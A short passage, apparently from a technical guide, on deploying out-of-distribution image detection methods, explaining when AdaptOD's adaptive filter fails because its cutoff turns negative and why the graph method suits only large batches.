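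AdaptOD and the graph method belong last because they depend on how images arrive. For AdaptOD, the test stream should contain a realistic share of unfamiliar images, and the user should confirm that the filter flags some images. If the standard deviation of $G$ on known images exceeds a third of its mean, the cutoff is negative. Because $G$ is always positive, the filter then flags nothing and the profile never changes. When the profile does change, the scale of the scores changes too, so a fixed threshold may no longer accept 95% of familiar images. The graph method is an option only for images that arrive in batches of thousands, and the user should test it at the batch size they will have in practice.
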